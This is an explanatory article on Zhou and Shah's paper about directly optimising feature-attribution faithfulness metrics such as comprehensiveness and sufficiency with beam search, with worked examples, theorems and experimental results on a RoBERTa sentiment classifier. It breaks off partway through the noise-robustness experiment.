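# Yilun Zhou and Julie Shah on the solvability of interpretability evaluation metrics

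## Feature attributions and the scores used to judge them

A feature attribution explains a single prediction by a machine learning model by giving each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. If a model rates a film review as positive, a feature attribution might give "superb" a high number and "the" a number near zero. Researchers have invented many methods for producing these numbers, and the methods often give different results. Researchers rely mostly on scores computed from the model's own predictions to tell better attributions from worse ones.

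*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022), by Yilun Zhou and Julie Shah, starts from the fact that a computer can search directly for the explanation that does best on these scores. Zhou and Shah asked why anyone computes explanations in some other way if a high score means a good explanation. Zhou was then a doctoral student at MIT, with Shah as adviser. They published the paper in May 2023 in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

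### Faithfulness

A model can be right for the wrong reason. Zhou and Shah give the example of a skin cancer detector that works by spotting surgery markers in the photograph. An explanation that exposes this is valuable, while one that highlights the patient's skin would mislead readers. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. It can also matter in law, because American lenders who refuse someone a loan must state their principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that when a model drives the decision, those reasons must match the model's real basis for it.

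Human approval cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, because people may find a highlighted passage convincing even though the model never relied on it. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) therefore distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. A direct test of faithfulness would compare the explanation with the model's true reasoning, but nobody has a description of that reasoning, because the explanation is supposed to provide it. Zhou and Shah therefore call the evaluation of faithfulness "fundamentally ill-posed".

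### Five explainers

An explainer is a method that produces feature attributions. Zhou and Shah compare five, all of which assign one number to each word:

- **Gradient** measures how sharply the model's output would respond to a tiny change in the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model.
- **Integrated gradients** adds up such gradients along a straight line from an all-zero embedding to the word's actual one.
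- **LIME** runs the model on many variants of the input with random words missing, fits a linear regression to the results, and takes the word's coefficient.
- **SHAP** estimates the word's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory: the average change in the prediction when the word joins each possible set of the other words.
- **Occlusion** deletes the word, leaves all the others in place, and records the drop in the prediction.

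Each method assumes in advance what makes a feature "important". Gradient methods, for example, use local sensitivity. Zhou and Shah therefore call these methods heuristic explainers, in contrast to an explainer that optimises an evaluation score.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers can't see a model's true reasoning, so they judge an attribution by the model's behaviour, on the principle that changing an important feature should have a large effect on the prediction. Comprehensiveness tests this by removing the features ranked most important, and sufficiency by keeping only those features.

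Take an input $x$ of $L$ words, and let $f(x)$ be the output that needs explaining, typically the probability of the class that the model predicts. An explanation $e$ ranks the words by importance. Now delete the most important word, then the second most important as well, and continue until nothing remains. Counting the untouched original, this gives $L+1$ inputs. Write $\tilde{x}_e^{(l)}$ for the input without its $l$ most important words. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the prediction across the sequence:

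$$\kappa(x,e)=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x)-f(\tilde{x}_e^{(l)})\right]$$

A high value is good. It means that the prediction fell early, when only the top-ranked words had gone.

For sufficiency, start from an empty input and insert the words from most to least important. Write $\hat{x}_e^{(l)}$ for the input that contains only the $l$ most important words. Sufficiency is the average gap that still separates the prediction from its full value:

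$$\sigma(x,e)=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x)-f(\hat{x}_e^{(l)})\right]$$

Here a low value is good because it means a few top-ranked words were enough to restore the prediction. Either score can be negative, since removing words sometimes raises a model's confidence.

The two scores need not agree. Shanklin and colleagues prove that they can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. An optimiser needs a single number, so Zhou and Shah subtract one score from the other to get the comp-suff difference, for which higher is better:

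$$\Delta(x,e)=\kappa(x,e)-\sigma(x,e)$$

They delete words outright, a common practice, and acknowledge that the model may then face sentences unlike those in its training data.

Definitions vary between papers, and some of the variations are harmless. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, average over $L$ steps where Zhou and Shah average over $L+1$. The extra step always contributes zero, because comprehensiveness begins with nothing deleted and sufficiency ends with everything restored. Leaving it out multiplies both scores by $(L+1)/L$ and cannot change which of two explanations of the same input scores better. Other variations change whether a higher score is better, so readers have to check the direction before comparing figures between papers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), sufficiency is the share of predictions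 that stay the same when the model sees only the top-ranked portions of the input, so higher is better. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reverses both directions, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are better.

### A model with three words

For example, the input to a made-up model can contain three words, A, B and C. The output is 0.1, plus 0.8 if A, B or both are present, plus 0.1 if C is present. The full input therefore gives 1.0 and the empty input 0.1. A and B are like two words of praise in a film review, either of which is enough for the model to classify the review as positive.

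Occlusion deletes one word at a time. Deleting A leaves the output at 1.0 because B is still there, and deleting B leaves it at 1.0 because A is. Deleting C lowers the output to 0.9. Occlusion therefore gives A and B zero and C 0.1, which ranks the least influential word first. Shapley values give A and B 0.4 each and C 0.1, because A and B each add 0.8 only when they enter before the other, which happens in half of all possible orders. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, describes the same problem with deletion in medical triage: if two warning signs in a patient's notes each suffice for an "immediate" rating, deleting one of them changes nothing.

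Occlusion favours the order C, A, B. (It leaves A and B tied, but they are interchangeable here, so breaking the tie the other way gives the same scores.) The two sequences run as follows:

| Step $l$ | Words left after deletion | Output | Drop | Words present after insertion | Output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C | 1.0 | 0 | none | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | A, B | 0.9 | 0.1 | C | 0.2 | 0.8 |
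| 2 | B | 0.9 | 0.1 | C, A | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | none | 0.1 | 0.9 | C, A, B | 1.0 | 0 |

The drops add up to 1.1, and dividing by the four steps gives a comprehensiveness of 0.275. The gaps add up to 1.7, so the sufficiency is 0.425. The comp-suff difference is −0.15.

Edin and colleagues note that sufficiency is comprehensiveness with the word order reversed. Any order and its reverse therefore have comp-suff differences of equal size and opposite sign, and the average over all possible orders is exactly zero. Occlusion's order scores below zero on this input, so it does worse than a random order would on average. That is a sensible result for an explanation that ranks C first, and it counts in favor of the two scores. Computing them involves deleting several words together, so they reflect a redundancy that occlusion misses.

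### How the two scores became standard

Both scores come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. It combines seven datasets, including film reviews, clinical trial reports and claims for fact-checking, in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. DeYoung and colleagues wanted to give research on explanations a shared standard like those that had sped up work on language understanding. Their version of the scores is coarser than Zhou and Shah's because it removes or keeps the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words instead of going word by word. On the film reviews, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 when random numbers were used as attributions. DeYoung and colleagues called how to measure faithfulness "an open question" and did not claim that their scores were the best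 available.

Two years later, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) made a stronger argument for the pair in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. They had noticed that popular scores contradict one another. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", sufficiency placed LIME's explanation last of four, while another score, which counts how many top-ranked words must be deleted before the model's decision changes, placed it first.

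To choose among six such scores, they built sets of 8,000 pairs of explanations. One explanation in each pair came from an explainer (LIME, occlusion or a gradient method) and the other consisted of random numbers. They then measured how often the explainer's output scored better than the random numbers, a rate they call diagnosticity. With BERT, a widely used language model, diagnosticity averaged 76.7 percent for comprehensiveness and 73.6 percent for sufficiency across three datasets. It was 8.1 percent for a score based only on whether deleting the top word flips the model's decision, largely because one deletion seldom does. With a smaller convolutional network, comprehensiveness and sufficiency again ranked first and second.

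The nearest rival, a correlation-based score called monotonicity, stayed within 0.3 percentage points of sufficiency on both models. It needed 87 runs of the model per explanation on average, while the two ERASER scores needed five, so the difference in computation did much to decide the choice. The test also sets a low bar. A score that beats random numbers reflects something about the model, but it may still be unable to rank LIME against SHAP correctly, and most papers use these scores to rank real explainers. The "faithful" explanation in each pair also came from the same kind of explainer that the scores are meant to judge. Chan and colleagues recognized this problem and claimed only that these explanations were "relatively faithful", since they had no ground truth to use instead.

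Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) still followed Zhou and Shah's recommendation in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, citing it as their reason for choosing comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five large language models and used the two scores, with explanations from LIME and a version of SHAP, to measure how faithfulness changed. It often got worse, sometimes while the model's accuracy held steady. They therefore used the scores to draw a conclusion about the models themselves, not only about explainers.

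More often, researchers use these scores to promote a new explainer. In *CID*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025) rank features by how much their values differ between altered inputs that flip a prediction and altered inputs that don't. They cite Zhou and Shah and print the same two formulas. On a diabetes dataset, their method had a comprehensiveness of 0.54, while LIME and SHAP each had 0.13, and they conclude that their method gives more faithful explanations. Their results on a second dataset, on heart disease, need caution because they include comprehensiveness values of 1.8 and sufficiency values of 2.7, and an average of differences between probabilities cannot exceed 1. Those values must be on a different scale from the one the printed formulas imply.

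### Goodhart's law

*CID* follows the procedure that Zhou and Shah had described as usual. Researchers pick a notion of importance, build an explainer on it, compute the scores, and claim an advance if their explainer outscores older ones. If the scores do represent quality, starting from a notion of importance seems unnecessary, because researchers could search directly for the explanation with the highest score.

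A standard method called beam search finds explanations that score higher than those of all five heuristic explainers, so the difficulty of the search does not justify the detour. The bigger worry is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 work on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down when a government uses it for control. Similarly, exam results indicate what pupils know until schools begin to teach for the exam.

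The law could apply to explanations in several ways. An optimised explanation might fit the exact deletions and insertions in the formulas but do badly on other scores that express the same principle. It might also reflect quirks of the model. When many words are already missing from a sentence, removing a harmless one may happen to change the prediction sharply, and the search would then rank that word highly even though it matters nowhere else. LIME and SHAP have some protection against this because they average over many partial sentences. Finally, an explanation with a high score might still fail to identify the right words in tests where researchers have arranged the training data so that they know which words the model must rely on.

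A high comp-suff difference cannot rebut any of these objections, because they are about whether that score can be trusted. Zhou and Shah therefore looked for evidence in other scores, in deliberate disturbance of the explanation, and in models whose reasoning is partly known. They concluded that their findings "largely dispel every concern", and they recommend the optimised explanation to practitioners.

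## What can be proved about optimising a metric

The idea of an explanation computed to win a test needs an exact definition. Zhou and Shah first orient every metric so that higher is better, which means reversing the sign of sufficiency. For a metric $m$ and an input $x$ of $L$ words, an explanation $e^*$ solves $m$ if

$$m(x,e^*)\ge m(x,e)\quad\text{for every } e\in\mathbb{R}^L$$

In other words, no other way of assigning numbers to the words of this input scores higher.

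An explanation with the best possible score trivially exists for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because both depend only on the order of the words and a sentence has finitely many orders. Accuracy also has an optimum, a classifier that gives the correct label every time, but nobody can reach it by optimising the test score because the examiner withholds the test labels. Explanation metrics don't depend on withheld information. Computing comprehensiveness requires the input, the explanation and the model, and whoever produces the explanation has all three. An explainer can therefore score many candidates and return the best one.

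Zhou and Shah call the withheld labels "privileged information". Tests with a planted ground truth, in which researchers build a known rule into the training data, also rely on privileged information, so an explainer can't solve them this way.

### Two metrics that occlusion solves

Sometimes an existing explainer solves a metric without any search. According to Zhou and Shah's first theorem, occlusion solves two metrics:

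- **Decision flip by removing the most important token** is 1 if deleting the top-ranked word changes the class that the model predicts, and 0 otherwise.
- **Deletion rank correlation** compares the attributions with the drops from deleting each word alone. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

For deletion rank correlation, the theorem is true almost by definition. Occlusion's attributions are the drops, and a list agrees perfectly with itself. (If all the drops are equal, the correlation is undefined.)

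For the decision flip, the theorem holds when there are two classes. The decision then changes when the predicted class falls below a probability of one half. Deleting the word with the largest drop leaves the lowest probability, so if any single deletion changes the decision, this one does. But Zhou and Shah state the theorem for any number of classes, and with three it can fail:

| Input | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Drop in class 1 | Predicted class |
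|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | – | 1 |
| Without word P | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Without word Q | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2 |

Occlusion ranks P above Q because deleting P causes the larger drop, but it scores 0 because deleting P doesn't change the decision. An explanation that ranks Q first scores 1. The mistake in the published proof is the inference that the word with the largest drop is "most likely to flip the decision". The theorem holds with a small change, which is to have occlusion measure the drop in the predicted class's lead over its strongest rival. Deleting P cuts that lead from 0.05 to 0.01, while deleting Q turns it into a deficit of 0.04. The error does not affect Zhou and Shah's experiments, since their model has only two classes.

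A perfect score on one of these metrics can also be very weak evidence that an explanation is good. In the three-word model from the previous section, occlusion ranks C, the least influential word, first, yet its deletion rank correlation is 1, the best possible. The Shapley values correctly put A and B above C, but their correlation is −1, the worst possible. If the model's decision changes at an output of 0.5, no single deletion flips it, so every explanation scores 0 on the decision-flip metric and therefore solves it. Zhou and Shah acknowledge that this metric may be too restrictive for inputs with redundant words, such as "This movie is great, superb and beautiful."

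### Why comprehensiveness and sufficiency permit a search

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency avoid that weakness, but no simple formula gives the best explanation for them, so an explainer has to search for it. The average sentence in Zhou and Shah's experiments has 19 words, which can be ordered in about $1.2\times10^{17}$ ways. Two properties make the search manageable.

A metric is value-agnostic if it depends only on how an explanation ranks the words. The attributions (5, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) then get the same score. This reduces the infinite set of possible explanations for an input of $L$ words to at most $L!$ cases.

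A metric is additive if it is a sum of terms that each depend only on the words at the top of the ranking:

$$m(x,e)=\sum_{l=0}^{L}h(x,e^{(l)})$$

Here $e^{(l)}$ contains the attributions of the $l$ most important words and hides the rest. Zhou and Shah's second theorem is that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the comp-suff difference are value-agnostic and additive. The proof is that deleting the top $l$ words, or keeping only those words, requires knowing which words they are, but not how the explanation ranks the others.

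An additive metric can be used to score an unfinished ordering. Once the first three places are filled, the terms up to $l=3$ are final, so a search can abandon a poor beginning without completing the ordering. For metrics that aren't additive, and so have no such partial score, Zhou and Shah suggest simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a complete ordering and gradually accepts fewer of those that worsen the score. For metrics that depend on the size of the attributions, they suggest gradient descent.

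Each term in the two scores depends on which words are in the top $l$ but not on their order, a property the published algorithm does not use. The beginnings "A, B" and "B, A" therefore have the same possible continuations, and only the better one needs to be kept, so an exact method can search sets of words instead of orderings. Nineteen words have $2^{19}$, or 524,288, subsets, which is slow but feasible to search. Each additional word doubles the number, so longer texts still need an approximation.

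### Beam search

The approximation that Zhou and Shah use is beam search, which builds orderings one word at a time and keeps only the most promising. For the comp-suff difference it works as follows:

1. Start with an empty ordering.
2. Extend each ordering kept so far by putting each unused word in the next place.
3. Compute the partial sum for each extension. This takes one run of the model without the chosen words and one with only the chosen words.
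4. Keep the $B$ extensions with the highest partial sums and discard the rest. $B$ is the beam size.
5. Repeat until every word has a place, then take the ordering with the highest total.
6. Give the first word in that ordering the number $L$, the next $L-1$, and so on down to 1.
7. Subtract one constant from all the numbers, chosen so that as many as possible have the same sign as the word's occlusion value.

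The last step shifts the numbers so that words that count against the prediction, such as "cursory" in a positive review, should get negative ones. The shift leaves the order unchanged, so it cannot affect the score. But the signs have the same problem with redundancy as occlusion. If a review contains two criticisms and either alone would lower the output by the full amount, occlusion gives both zero, so the shift won't necessarily make them negative.

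The search has $L$ rounds. Each round extends up to $B$ orderings by one word, trying every word not yet used, which is about half the words on average. Each extension takes two runs of the model, so the total is about $B\times L^2$ runs. Edin and colleagues give the same rate of growth, compared with $L!$ for trying every ordering. With 19 words and a beam size of 100, the search takes a little over 30,000 runs.

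Beam search can miss the optimum, because the best ordering may have a weak beginning that the search discards. Edin and colleagues therefore start with a beam size of 1 and double it until the result has barely changed twice in a row. This stopping rule is sensible, but it does not guarantee that no better ordering exists.

The resulting explanation also contains only ranks. On the project page, Zhou and Shah explain a positive prediction for "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness." The sentence's eleven parts, counting punctuation, have attributions from −0.5 to 9.5 in steps of exactly 1. "Beautiful" gets 9.5, "triumph" 8.5 and "its" 7.5. A reader could easily conclude that "its" matters almost as much as "triumph", but 7.5 means only that "its" ranked third. LIME or SHAP could show a large gap between second and third place. Zhou and Shah acknowledge this limit and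 reply that popular metrics rarely consider the attribution values anyway. That is a fair reply about how researchers evaluate explanations, but it does not help someone who needs to know whether a feature had a large or tiny effect.

### Solving the three-word model

The three-word model is small enough to solve by hand. A and B are interchangeable, so only three orders differ:

| Order | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comp-suff difference (higher is better) |
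|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.425 | 0.275 | 0.15 |
| A, C, B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.275 | 0.425 | −0.15 |

Suppose beam search optimises the comp-suff difference and keeps a single ordering. At each step it scores the chosen words by the drop when they are deleted minus the gap that remains when only they are present. A scores 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 and C scores 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7, so the search picks A (or B, which ties). After A, adding B gives 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and adding C gives 0.1 − 0 = 0.1, so B comes second and C last. This is the best order, with a difference of 0.15, while occlusion's order, C, A, B, is the worst.

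Comprehensiveness alone is harder to optimise. In the first round the search can only compare the drops from deleting one word, as occlusion does. With a single beam it therefore picks C, as occlusion does, and ends at 0.275. With a beam size of 2, the search also keeps A. One round later "A, B" has a partial sum of 0.8, against 0.2 for "C, A", and the search eventually reaches 0.425, the highest score any explanation of this prediction can get. A single beam is enough for the comp-suff difference because its insertion half gives A credit in the first round for restoring most of the output on its own.

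The two scores can also disagree about the best explanation. In the table, the order A, C, B has the best sufficiency and the worst comprehensiveness. Once A is present, B adds nothing and C adds 0.1, so C should come next if the goal is to rebuild the prediction from as few words as possible, but removing all the evidence requires deleting B next. Subtracting one score from the other settles the conflict by giving them equal weight. The choice of weights hardly matters in this example, because A, C, B would win only if sufficiency counted more than seven times as much as comprehensiveness. The margin may be narrower for other models.

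### The definition-evaluation duality

Zhou and Shah turn an evaluation metric into an explainer by using beam search to look for the explanation that scores best on it. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, had already optimised directly for small image regions that suffice for a classification or whose removal prevents it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, had also searched for sets of words with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness.

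Zhou and Shah add that the conversion also works in the other direction. Take any explainer $d$ and score explanations by how close they come to its output:

$$m(x,e)=-\lVert e-d(x)\rVert$$

The explainer $d$ gets zero on this metric, the highest possible score. Any metric can therefore be used to define an explainer, and any explainer to define a metric, such that the explainer gets the best possible score on the metric. Zhou and Shah call this the definition-evaluation duality. Researchers have used gradients almost only to define explanations and comprehensiveness almost only to evaluate them, although mathematically either could do both.

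An earlier paper had already worked out a detailed case. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an explanation as a forecast of how the output will respond to changes in the input. If $I$ is a random change subtracted from the input, infidelity is the average squared error of the forecast:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(e)=\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^{\top}e-\left[f(x)-f(x-I)\right]\right)^2\right]$$

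Lower is better, and the optimum needs no search. Provided that the matrix $\mathbb{E}[II^{\top}]$ has an inverse, the best explanation is the solution of a least-squares regression:

$$e^*=\left(\mathbb{E}[II^{\top}]\right)^{-1}\mathbb{E}\left[I\left(f(x)-f(x-I)\right)\right]$$

Which method scores best depends on the changes the evaluator chooses. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient scores best for tiny changes to one feature at a time, occlusion for deleting one feature at a time, and Shapley values for deleting sets of features with a particular weighting. In the three-word model, when only A is missing, occlusion correctly predicts no drop, while the Shapley value predicts a drop of 0.4. When all three words are missing, the Shapley values add up to the true drop of 0.9, while the occlusion values add up to 0.1.

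Zhou and Shah also consider sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Although low sensitivity seems desirable, an explanation that is the same for every input achieves the best score while containing no information about the model. Solving a metric can expose a defect in it, because people can check whether the explanation that scores best is a good one.

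This limits what researchers can conclude when a new method outscores older ones. A higher comprehensiveness score shows that the new method is closer to the optimum of that metric. It is evidence of greater faithfulness only if there are independent reasons to trust the metric, because each of the older methods would win on some other metric. Direct search is also the natural baseline for such comparisons. *CID*, for example, reports a new method that outscored LIME and SHAP on comprehensiveness. A direct search on the same score would have shown how much room for improvement remained and whether a new notion of importance was necessary to reach the new method's score.

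Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove a related limit in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They show that eight popular methods, including LIME, occlusion, gradients and a version of SHAP, all fit a simple function to the model near the input. The methods differ in how they measure error and in the neighbourhood, the set of altered inputs on which the fit has to be good. Let $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error across all inputs that any function in the simple class $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve in approximating the model $f$. Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem: however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$. They conclude that looking for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood is futile.

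The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. If the model itself belongs to the simple class, $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. The proof also builds a neighbourhood around an input on which the explanation fails, and that neighbourhood may not matter to anyone. A researcher can still claim that a method is best for a stated kind of alteration. The theorem also does not apply directly to the result of beam search, which ranks words without predicting any outputs.

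The duality doesn't make all metrics equally good. Defending a metric that measures distance from LIME's output would require first showing that LIME is right, which Zhou and Shah recognise as circular. Comprehensiveness has its own rationale, which is that the model's output should fall when the important words are removed. Zhou and Shah propose that researchers judge explanations by "demonstrable utility", meaning a measurable benefit in a practical task, such as finding a spurious correlation or auditing a model for fairness.

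### When criteria contradict each other

The three-word model has already produced one disagreement between two reasonable metrics. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each choose a different winner. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20 on the full input. Deleting features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations and compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness from each one's top two features:

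| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity here uses single deletions, so an explanation that lists the drop in output from deleting each of the four features gets a perfect score. But the same explanation is the worst on sufficiency, because the model outputs only 1 when given just features 1 and 2. Features 3 and 4 do best on comprehensiveness because deleting them leaves that same output of 1. The model is not especially unusual, since adding a feature never lowers its output, and dividing its outputs by 20 turns them into probabilities.

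The proof shows that such reversals are possible but not how common they are. It also uses a fixed set of two features, while Zhou and Shah average over every number of features, from none to all. Averaging does not remove the problem, because in the three-word model the order A, B, C still has the best average comprehensiveness and A, C, B the best average sufficiency.

Shanklin and colleagues do not think that one of these criteria must be the true measure of faithfulness. Calling words important can mean that the model's prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and either can be true when the other is false. Which meaning applies depends on what people use the explanation for, so the choice of metric needs to be justified by that use.

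They test this view on the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values credit each of the first two factors with 2 points, so a notice limited to two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would remove all 4 points. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

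Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve that case but fail when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one then changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. Occlusion has the same problem with A and B. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose of the notices supports comparing applicants with people who narrowly qualified, but does not settle how to treat interactions between factors.

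Their standard is stricter than the one used to justify the comp-suff difference. Zhou and Shah infer the quality of comprehensiveness and sufficiency "loosely" from how widely researchers have adopted them. Wide adoption makes the two scores a reasonable target for an experiment on optimisation, but a lender or an auditor would still need a reason to think they suit the decision the explanation has to support.

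## Experiments that optimise the score

Zhou and Shah tested direct optimisation on one model and one dataset. The model was a public RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The sentences came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), where each has a human rating from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Zhou and Shah discarded sentences rated between 0.4 and 0.6, which left few ambiguous cases. The remaining sentences averaged 19 words. To produce the explanation they called E*, Zhou and Shah deleted words outright and searched with a beam size of 100.

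### Results on the optimised score

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comp-suff difference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E* | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
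| Random numbers | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

E* had the best comprehensiveness, the best sufficiency and the best difference between the two. Zhou and Shah take this as a sign that one explanation could be both optimally comprehensive and optimally sufficient. The table doesn't establish that, because it compares E* with six other methods and not with the best attainable value of each measure. In the three-word model, no order has both the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency.

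E* was also slightly faster than LIME, taking 4.37 seconds on a single RTX 3080 graphics card compared with LIME's 4.75. With a beam size of 1, the search took only 0.38 seconds and reached a difference of 0.697, still well above LIME's. Widening the beam from 1 to 100 raised comprehensiveness from 0.717 to 0.740 but left sufficiency at 0.020.

In an earlier comparison, Hase and colleagues gave every method the same amount of computation and included random search, which tries random explanations and keeps the best. LIME, integrated gradients and three of their four search methods failed to beat random search consistently. Only the fourth, which runs several local searches in parallel, did, leading the runner-up by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness and 5.4 on sufficiency. Zhou and Shah's search method, E*, beat the heuristic explainers, but their random baseline is much weaker than random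 search because it doesn't select the best of many attempts. Their results therefore don't show how much of E*'s lead comes from beam search and how much from trying many candidates.

### Four metrics outside the objective

To see whether E* had merely fitted the exact formulas, Zhou and Shah scored every explainer on four metrics that the search had not optimised:

| Explainer | Decision flips after one deletion (higher is better) | Share of words deleted before the decision flips (lower is better) | Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) | Insertion rank correlation (higher is better) |
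|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| E* | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 | 0.468 |
| Gradient | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 | 0.521 |
| Random numbers | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

Occlusion solves the single-deletion metric when there are two classes, so 26.4 percent is the highest value any explainer could reach. Deleting E*'s top word flips the decision in about 95 percent of the sentences where deleting one word can flip it. On deletion rank correlation, however, LIME clearly beats E*. This is only mild evidence against E*, because the metric can penalise a correct ranking, as it did in the three-word model.

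E* wins outright on the share of words deleted before the decision flips, but this metric is close to being a copy of the target. Suppose that the model outputs 1 until the $k$-th deletion flips its decision, and 0 from then on. For a sentence of $L$ words, comprehensiveness is then

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{k}{L+1}$$

and the share of words deleted is $k/L$. The two numbers add up to almost exactly 1, and an explanation that improves one must improve the other. Real outputs are less abrupt, yet the published averages come close: they add up to 0.99 for E*, 0.97 for SHAP and 0.96 for LIME. An explanation with the best comprehensiveness was therefore very likely to win here too.

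The insertion rank correlation gave the strangest result, ranking random numbers first and LIME last. This metric adds words to an empty input from least to most important and measures whether the output rises steadily. Zhou and Shah trace the problem to words that count against the prediction. These words rank lowest by convention, so they enter first and lower the output before the other words raise it. A good explanation therefore produces a U-shaped curve, which the metric penalises.

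To illustrate the flaw, suppose a model outputs 0.5 for an empty review, "superb" adds 0.3, "funny" adds 0.1 and "slow" subtracts 0.2.

| Ranking, most important word first | Output as words enter, least important first | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| superb, funny, slow | 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.4 |
| funny, superb, slow | 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.8 |
| slow, superb, funny | 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8 |

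The correct ranking scores 0.4. A ranking that presents "slow" as the main reason for a positive prediction scores 0.8, and the average over all six possible rankings is 0.53.

Zhou and Shah found no good way to fix the metric. Ranking words by the size of their attributions, regardless of sign, barely changed the result. Dropping all words with negative attributions would let an explainer get a perfect correlation almost automatically, by shifting its attributions until only the top word stayed above zero. Zhou and Shah were right to set the metric aside, although when Chan and colleagues tested it earlier under the name monotonicity, it favoured real explainers over random numbers about as often as sufficiency did.

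Without that metric, the case against Goodhart's law rests on three others, one of which nearly duplicates the target. Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness metric as a set of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Zhou and Shah's alternatives vary the second and third, but all of them alter the input by deleting words. The results make it unlikely that E* depends on the precise formulas, but it could still depend on how this model reacts to sentences with missing words.

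Zhou and Shah suggest adding further metrics to the objective if E* needs to do well on them. In a related approach, *DeepFaith* (2025) reformulates six faithfulness metrics to derive a single objective, and trains a neural network to generate explanations that meet it. The network outperformed existing explainers on faithfulness in 12 image, text and tabular tasks. The paper also contains a proof that one explanation can be optimal on all six metrics. This result must depend on the choice of metrics or on assumptions about the model, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency have different optima even in the three-word model. Adding metrics to the objective also leaves fewer for an independent check.

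### Noise in the ranking

Zhou and Shah tested whether the search had exploited quirks of the model, such as a sharp drop in one particular fragment of a sentence. They converted each explanation to ranks and added independent random noise to every rank, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. They then sorted the words again and recomputed the metrics.

After this reshuffling, a word is deleted from different fragments than the ones the search had chosen for it. If its influence was a fluke, deleting it should no longer have much effect, and E*'s scores should collapse while the other explainers' scores decline gently. At $s=4$, a high level of noise for sentences of about 19 words, two neighbouring words swap order 43 percent of the time, and words ten places apart do so about 4 percent of the time.

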